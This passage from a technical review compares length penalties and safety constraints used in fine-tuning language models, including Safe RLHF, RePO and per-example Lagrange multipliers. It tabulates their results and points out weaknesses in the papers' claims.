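| Fixed at 0.01 | 2,897 | 45.6% |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 1,528 | 41.5% |
| Adaptive | 1,643 | 47.1% |

The adaptive run is clearly better than any of the three, but it reached a length between those for 0.01 and 0.05, and nobody tried a value in that range. The first two rows also show an odd result: a coefficient of 0.001 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points while barely changing the length. This could be ordinary variation between runs or an effect of group normalization, which can cancel the coefficient.

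The adaptive method has its own settings, but the results don't seem very sensitive to them. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, changing the multiplier's step size tenfold and halving its cap kept the test length between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens and changed accuracy by less than a point. All four models still exceeded the limit by about 40%.

Li and colleagues fixed the coefficient in each non-adaptive run at the adaptive multiplier's starting value. With DeepSeek-1.5B, adapting the multiplier made answers 762 tokens shorter and 2.4 points more accurate on mathematics. With Qwen3-4B and a limit of 8,000, the two versions were indistinguishable, at 12,042 and 12,072 tokens. With a limit of 12,000, the fixed version was 0.8 points more accurate on unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues attribute that result to the adaptive version in the text, but their table lists it under the fixed one.

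Wu and colleagues compared their switching rule with an adaptive multiplier. On the familiar sources, the multiplier gave 82.3% accuracy at 2,461 tokens, and a one-stage version of their method gave 84.5% at 2,550. They say multipliers need careful tuning but describe no search for good settings, so the difference may mostly reflect a poorly chosen step size.

### Length penalties from larger developers

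The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a length penalty as a soft constraint, a term in the reward that keeps responses shorter. The penalty may or may not include a specific limit. Gao and colleagues report that Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 with a penalty proportional to length, which has a coefficient but no threshold. They also report that DAPO, a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalizes responses that exceed a set maximum, and that Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with a reward that falls as a response's length gets further from a target.

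NVIDIA's DLER sets a length limit and has no penalty coefficient, because a response over the limit gets no reward even if it is correct. This limit applies to each response in training, whereas the limits in LACONIC and LEASH apply to the average response length.

The *DLER* paper also offers evidence that the form of the penalty matters less than the optimizer. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO steadily lost accuracy on AIME. Normalizing rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch, instead of each group's, let accuracy recover after about 100 steps, to around 3% above GRPO at a similar length. At the start of training, nearly half the prompts had no answer that earned any reward, mostly because all 16 answers ran over the limit. Filtering out such prompts and loosening the cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability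 recovered the rest of the lost accuracy. With these changes, more elaborate length penalties no longer improved the trade-off between accuracy and length, but only moved the model along it.

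## Fine-tuning experiments with safety constraints, on average and for each prompt

The safety of an answer, unlike its length, is a matter of judgment, and most safety experiments train against a learned cost model. The most informative results therefore come from tests with prompts outside the training set and a judge other than the cost model.

### Safe RLHF as the common starting point

Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer about how to become a serial killer would rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. The researchers trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. During reinforcement learning, they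 used a single adaptive multiplier to weigh the average cost against the reward.

The researchers ran this procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Learned reward and cost models scored the results, and human evaluators who compared the models found that both helpfulness and harmlessness improved. The adaptive multiplier also balanced the two better than a fixed weighting of reward and cost.

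Later researchers use Safe RLHF as a baseline and build on its data and models. Peng and colleagues train and test with its cost model, Pandit and colleagues reuse its reward model and training procedure, and Hounie and colleagues use one of its cost models as a judge. Sharing these resources makes the studies easier to compare, but a flaw in the shared data could affect them all.

### Certifiable Safe RLHF's fixed coefficient

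Pandit and colleagues modified Safe RLHF by replacing its cost model with their own safety classifier and its adaptive multiplier with a hinge penalty whose coefficient was fixed at 20.

This hinge may never have switched off. The classifier's cost is a probability between 0 and 1, but the listed thresholds are −0.4 and −0.5. Under the printed formula, the average cost always exceeds these thresholds, so the penalty is linear with a coefficient of 20. If the code instead adds the threshold to the cost, as Dai and colleagues do, the limit is an average unsafe probability of 0.4 or 0.5, which is extremely loose. The trained model's violation rates are far below that limit, which fits the always-on penalty better.

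A test comparing a coefficient that varied between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30 supports the same conclusion. With the varying coefficient, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, remained unsafe. At 30, every answer had a cost in the safe region, but many received much lower helpfulness scores. A hinge on the average has the same optimum at every sufficiently large coefficient, whereas a linear penalty keeps pushing the cost down. Overshooting from large steps could also explain the loss of helpfulness. The test is weak evidence about the best coefficient because the two coefficients differ both in size and in whether they adapt, and because the costs come from the classifier used in training.

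Human evaluators compared the finished model with three others on 1,172 test prompts, including some jailbreaks. SACPO, one of the other methods, trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps, and P-SACPO is a variant of it. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Compared with | Win rate for helpfulness | Win rate for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54% | 59% |
| SACPO | 60% | 52% |
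| P-SACPO | 57% | 51% |

Pandit and colleagues summarize these results as a preference of about 60% for both qualities, but only two of the six figures are that high. On harmlessness, the model won 554 comparisons against SACPO and lost 509. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Against P-SACPO, 81% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

The model did much better than Safe RLHF on jailbreaks. On 120 new prompts, the classifier marked 14 of the model's answers as unsafe, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF. Since the model had trained against this classifier, the results on JailbreakBench, an outside benchmark of 200 prompts in ten categories, are more convincing. People judged 17 of the model's answers unsafe (8.5%), compared with 86 for Safe RLHF (43%). The classifier's dataset included 200 prompts modeled on JailbreakBench, which may have helped the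 model on this benchmark.

The definition of a violation also matters, because the classifier's training labels count any response that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. In one example, a user asked how citizens in a dystopian novel could smuggle information past surveillance. The answer suggested secret codes and encrypted messages, and the human label was "unsafe".

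### Separating the penalty from the cost model

Pandit and colleagues trained models with all four combinations of cost model and penalty. The table gives the share of safe answers. WildGuard is a safety classifier developed by other researchers.

| Cost model | Penalty | Own prompts, human judges | JailbreakBench, human judges | JailbreakBench, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | adaptive | 64.0% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
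| Safe RLHF | fixed | 70.3% | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | adaptive | 75.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | fixed | 93.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |

According to the human judges, changing only the penalty raised safety on JailbreakBench by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 points with the new one. Changing only the cost model raised it by 14 points with the adaptive multiplier and by 24 points with the fixed coefficient. The new cost model and its data therefore contributed somewhat more than the new penalty.

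Blanket refusal does not explain the gain. On JailbreakBench, the share of answers that people considered both safe and helpful rose from 47.0% with neither change to 85.5% with both changes.

These runs isolate the change of penalty, but they don't establish that a hinge is better than an adaptive multiplier. The fixed coefficient may have penalized violations more heavily. If the limit was an average cost of 0.4, a model with 29% unsafe answers could already have been within it, and dual ascent would not have raised the multiplier to reduce violations further. A fairer test would compare the two methods' helpfulness at the same measured cost.

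"Certifiable" refers to the theorem about the optimum of the penalized objective, and that theorem does not cover a particular trained network. Pandit and colleagues note that new jailbreaks may defeat the model.

Their guarantee for choosing among several candidate answers does hold when the model is in use, but it covers only the classifier's score. In a test with ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged four of the 80 selected answers unsafe.

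The JailbreakBench results could support a statistical certificate. If the 200 prompts were a random sample, 17 failures would give a 95% upper bound of about 12.5% on the failure rate for similar prompts. That is much lower than Safe RLHF's rate, but "certifiable" suggests a much stronger assurance.

### How an average limit hides unsafe answers

Under an average constraint on graded costs, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues demonstrated this "safety compensation" by training Alpaca-7B on sets of prompts for which its average cost started above, near or below zero. They ran each comparison with five random seeds. When the average started below zero, nearly half the answers were unsafe, but the average constraint was already satisfied and so put little pressure on the model to reduce violations. In the last steps of training, about a third of the 128 answers in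 a batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO).

RePO penalizes the positive part of each response's cost. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda \max(c(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL},$$

so an answer with a cost of −10 earns no more credit than one with a cost of −1. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average of $\max(c, 0)$, until it reaches a cap. Safe batches leave it unchanged, so unlike an ordinary multiplier it never falls.

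Peng and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to forbidding every unsafe response if $\lambda$ can rise without limit, because any policy with a violation then receives an infinite penalty. But their algorithm caps $\lambda$ at 15 for Alpaca-7B, so it applies a hinge penalty with a finite coefficient to each response. It also uses one coefficient for all prompts rather than a separate constraint for each.

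The rising coefficient $\lambda$ has less effect than one would expect from the objective. For unsafe responses, the algorithm divides the reward and cost terms by $1+\lambda$, so the cost's weight is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which stays below 1. It also scales the reward by 0.1. As $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 15, the weight on an unsafe response's cost goes from 5 to about 9.4 times the weight on a safe response's reward. This ratio stays below 10 however large $\lambda$ becomes, a limit set by the developer's choice of reward scale.

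### RePO's results with two judges

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The cost model used in training judged answers to test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset. GPT-4o judged answers to 100 of these prompts and to 418 prompts from four other sets. The last three columns give the share of unsafe answers.

| Model | Average cost | Training cost model | GPT-4o, 100 familiar prompts | GPT-4o, all prompts |
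|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained for safety | 6.24 | 56% | 52% | 76% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9% | 19% | 49% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 19% | 31% | 41% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 4% | 6% | 28% |
| Llama-3B, untrained for safety | 7.51 | 58% | 63% | 78% |
| Llama-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23% | 27% | 54% |
| Llama-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 46% | 65% | 75% |
| Llama-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 9% | 14% | 31% |

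Llama fine-tuned with Safe RLHF had an average cost well below the limit of zero on new prompts because its safe answers compensated for its unsafe ones. The same cost model judged 23% of its answers unsafe.

RePO produced the fewest unsafe answers in every column without losing helpfulness. On Alpaca-7B, its average reward rose by 1.01, while Safe RLHF's fell by 0.71. On Llama, SACPO gained more reward than RePO but improved safety only slightly.

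RePO's safety rate on Alpaca-7B fell from 96% when judged by the training cost model to 72% when judged by GPT-4o, mostly because the prompts also changed. On the familiar prompts, GPT-4o rated 94% of the answers safe. The rate was only 49% on prompts about physical safety, such as a request to justify holding soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque.

Some of the difference between RePO and Safe RLHF may come from the training settings, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the rectified cost alone. They used a released Safe RLHF model for Alpaca-7B, and for Llama they trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's.

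### A multiplier for every training example

Hounie and colleagues give each training example its own constraint and multiplier instead of constraining an average over examples. In their safety task, the model has to stay close to a helpful reference model on ordinary instructions. Its refusal probability must also be above a minimum on every harmful prompt and below a maximum on every harmless one.

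Let $\ell_i$ be the task loss on example $i$, and let $v_i$ be the amount by which the example exceeds its limit, which is negative when there is slack. The training loss is the average over examples of

$$\ell_i + \alpha\left[v_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\right]_+^2 - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha}.$$

This is the usual augmented Lagrangian with $\rho = 2\alpha$, applied to each example. The gradient of the example's constraint gets the weight $[\lambda_i + 2\alpha v_i]_+$, and the multiplier changes by

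$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \eta\,\max\left(v_i,\; -\frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\right).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $\eta$ is 0.1 and an example's multiplier is 0.4. If the example exceeds its limit by 0.5, its constraint has a weight of 1.4 and the multiplier rises to 0.45. If it has slack of 0.1, the weight is 0.2 and the multiplier falls to 0.39. If it has slack of 0.5, the weight is zero, so its constraint doesn't restrict the model from improving at its task.

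The algorithm updates only the multipliers of examples in the current batch and takes one model step per update. It already computes $v_i$ for the training loss, so updating the multipliers adds negligible work. In a timing test, an epoch took 910 seconds with separate multipliers and 939 seconds with a single average constraint.

If an example could not meet its limit because its prompt was mislabeled or its requirement was contradictory, its multiplier would rise each time training visited it. Hounie and colleagues therefore let the algorithm loosen example $i$'s limit by $u_i$, with a penalty of $\beta u_i^2$. Lowering $\beta$ makes the limits less strict and gives the task more priority.

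The best $u_i$ equals the remaining excess, so this learned relaxation amounts to a squared penalty of $\beta[v_i]_+^2$ on each example. At the solution, the multiplier is $2\beta u_i$. With a $\beta$ of 10, an example stuck at 0.3 over its limit would have a multiplier of 6 instead of one that grows forever. The printed update rule disagrees with the derivation in the appendix because it has an extra factor of $\beta$ in the term that shrinks the multipliers. Implementing the printed rule would therefore lead to different final multipliers.

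### Results for safety and tool use

For the safety task, Hounie and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on about 12,000 harmful prompts involving violence, financial crime and privacy violations. They kept only prompts whose labels all annotators agreed on. The table shows refusals on 600 held-out prompts of the same kinds. A cost model from the Safe RLHF project judged harmlessness on another dataset. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, compares the fine-tuned model's helpfulness with the starting model's. A limit closer to zero is stricter.

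| Constraint | Refused | Harmless | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average, limit −0.32 | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average, limit −0.28 | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average, limit −0.24 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Each example | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Each example, relaxed with $\beta = 20$ | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Each example, relaxed with $\beta = 5$ | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

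A strict enough average limit also produced refusals on all 600 prompts, but it lowered the win rate by 8.8 points, compared with 5 points for separate constraints. The average limit may also be less reliable. In a second table, the harmlessness rate is 78%, plus or minus 30 points, for the strictest average limit and 96%, plus or minus 2, for separate constraints.

The relaxed version has no clear advantage. With a $\beta$ of 20, it refused about as often as the model with an average limit of −0.28 and had a higher win rate, but fewer of its answers were harmless (76.6% compared with 88.0%).

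The limits apply to the average log-probability per token of the stored refusal, which is only a proxy for refusing. A value of −0.24 corresponds to a typical token probability of 79%, so a stored refusal of ten tokens would have a probability of about 9%. The model can still refuse in other words, and the refusal count includes responses that begin with any of several common phrases.

The tool-calling task shows how a constraint that only has to hold on average can let a model do well on one group of examples and badly on another. For each request, the model had to call a tool, ask for missing information, say that no suitable tool was available or answer directly. The constraints required a high probability for the correct behavior and a low one for the others. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three runs of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. An F1 score combines the share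 of a category's cases that the model finds with the share of its choices of that category that are correct.

| Constraint | Tool call | Follow-up question | Unable to answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear penalty | 74.3 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 70.4 |
| Average | 77.1 | 60.2 | 87.1 | 74.8 |
| Each example | 79.3 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| Each example, relaxed | 79.6 | 76.9 | 80.0 | 78.8 |

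The average constraint did best at recognizing unanswerable requests and worst at asking follow-up questions, where its score also varied by 12 points between runs. Separate constraints gave more even results, but CPO, an existing preference-training method, scored higher overall, with an average of 80.1. On a second model of similar size, separate constraints scored 83.5, compared with 82.0 for the average constraint and 78.7 for CPO.

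### The mean and the tail in re-ranking

In the third task, a model ranked ten passages for each search query. It had to favor short passages while scoring the correct passage at least a set margin above each of the nine wrong ones. This task gives a good view of the whole distribution of violations, including its *tail* (the worst cases), which Hounie and colleagues summarize by averaging over the worst 5%.

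In the table, a lead is the correct passage's score minus a wrong passage's score. The reported values appear to measure this lead from zero, not from each method's own limit. Reciprocal rank is 1 when the correct passage comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on.

| Constraint | Mean lead | Mean deficit in worst 5% | Average reciprocal rank | Average tokens in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
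| Average, margin 50 | 59 | 112 | 0.505 | 45 |
| Average, margin 100 | 155 | 145 | 0.637 | 64 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 162 | 112 | 0.594 | 62 |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 185 | 21 | 0.619 | 72 |
| Each example, margin 3 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.743 | 67 |
| Each example, relaxed with $\beta = 10$ | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.706 | 59 |
| Relevance only, no length objective | – | – | 0.740 | 74 |

Doubling the average margin from 50 to 100 raised the mean lead but made the tail worse. The model with average constraints met its limit through very large leads on easy queries. Separate constraints for each query kept both the leads and the deficits small, and matched the relevance-only model's ranking with passages about 9% shorter.

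The raw deficits exaggerate the difference between the methods, since multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would not change its rankings. Reciprocal rank avoids this problem, and separate constraints still do better on it. Hounie and colleagues conclude that larger fixed penalties leave the worst violations largely unchanged, but their full results contradict this. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 10 reduced the mean deficit in the worst 5% from 224 to 21.

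### How much the multipliers contribute

Hounie and colleagues compared the augmented Lagrangian with the plain one on re-ranking, with a margin of 3. The best augmented run had a tail deficit of 2.5 and a reciprocal rank of 0.743, compared with 3.5 and 0.711 for the best plain run. Their full table lists a tail deficit of 1.5 for what seems to be the same augmented run. With the plain Lagrangian, reducing the multiplier's step size from 1 to 0.001 lowered the reciprocal rank to 0.488. With the augmented version, the reciprocal rank stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1.

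This stability suggests that most of the penalty's effect came from the squared term. Each multiplier changes once per pass through the data, so ten times in these runs. In the run where multipliers started at zero with a step size of 0.001, each ended at no more than about 0.01 times its example's average excess, while the squared term contributes twice the current excess. That run therefore used almost a pure squared penalty on each example, yet its reciprocal rank was within 0.02 of the best. In the safety runs, with an $\alpha$ of 1,000 and a multiplier step of 1, the squared term dominates until the excess becomes very small.

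The main comparisons use a linear fixed penalty, so they do not test this explanation. A fixed squared penalty on each example would be a better baseline. If it performed as well, developers could get most of the benefit without storing multipliers.

### New prompts and reinforcement learning

The effects of separate constraints do not always carry over to new prompts. On a smaller safety dataset, Hounie and colleagues found that separate constraints shifted the distribution of the model's likelihoods for unsafe responses on the training data but barely changed it on the test data. The team then switched to the larger dataset used for the safety results above. In a test with preference data, separate constraints made the model rank 5% more training pairs correctly than an existing method did, but gave no improvement on test pairs.

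All of these experiments used supervised training on stored answers and models with at most 7 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm would have to estimate each prompt's violation rate from the model's own responses. With eight responses per prompt in each of ten passes, a prompt with a constant violation rate of 1% would show no violations about 45% of the time. These experiments do not show that separate multipliers work with such sparse and noisy signals.

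### Which constraints held on new prompts

The table compares each method's stated constraint with the verdict of a judge other than the cost model used in its training.

| Method | Stated constraint | Independent judgment on new prompts | Constraint delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | average cost at most zero | 19% unsafe on familiar kinds of prompts (GPT-4o, Alpaca-7B) | not testable from safety verdicts alone |
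| Certifiable Safe RLHF | average cost within an unclear threshold | 8.5% unsafe on JailbreakBench (people) | probably, if the limit was 0.4 or 0.5 |
| RePO | no response with a positive cost | 6% unsafe on familiar kinds of prompts (GPT-4o, Alpaca-7B) | no |
| Multiplier for each example | high refusal probability on every harmful prompt | 0.2% not refused (phrase matching) | nearly, if refusals stand in for the stated probability |

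The last result is the strongest. A refusal rate of 99.8% on 600 prompts means about one failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 0.8% on the failure rate for similar prompts, assuming the researchers did not use those prompts to choose the settings. The test is also narrow, because the phrase matcher detects the kind of wording the model learned to produce. On the second dataset, the Safe RLHF project's cost model still classified 3.4% of the same model's answers as harmful.
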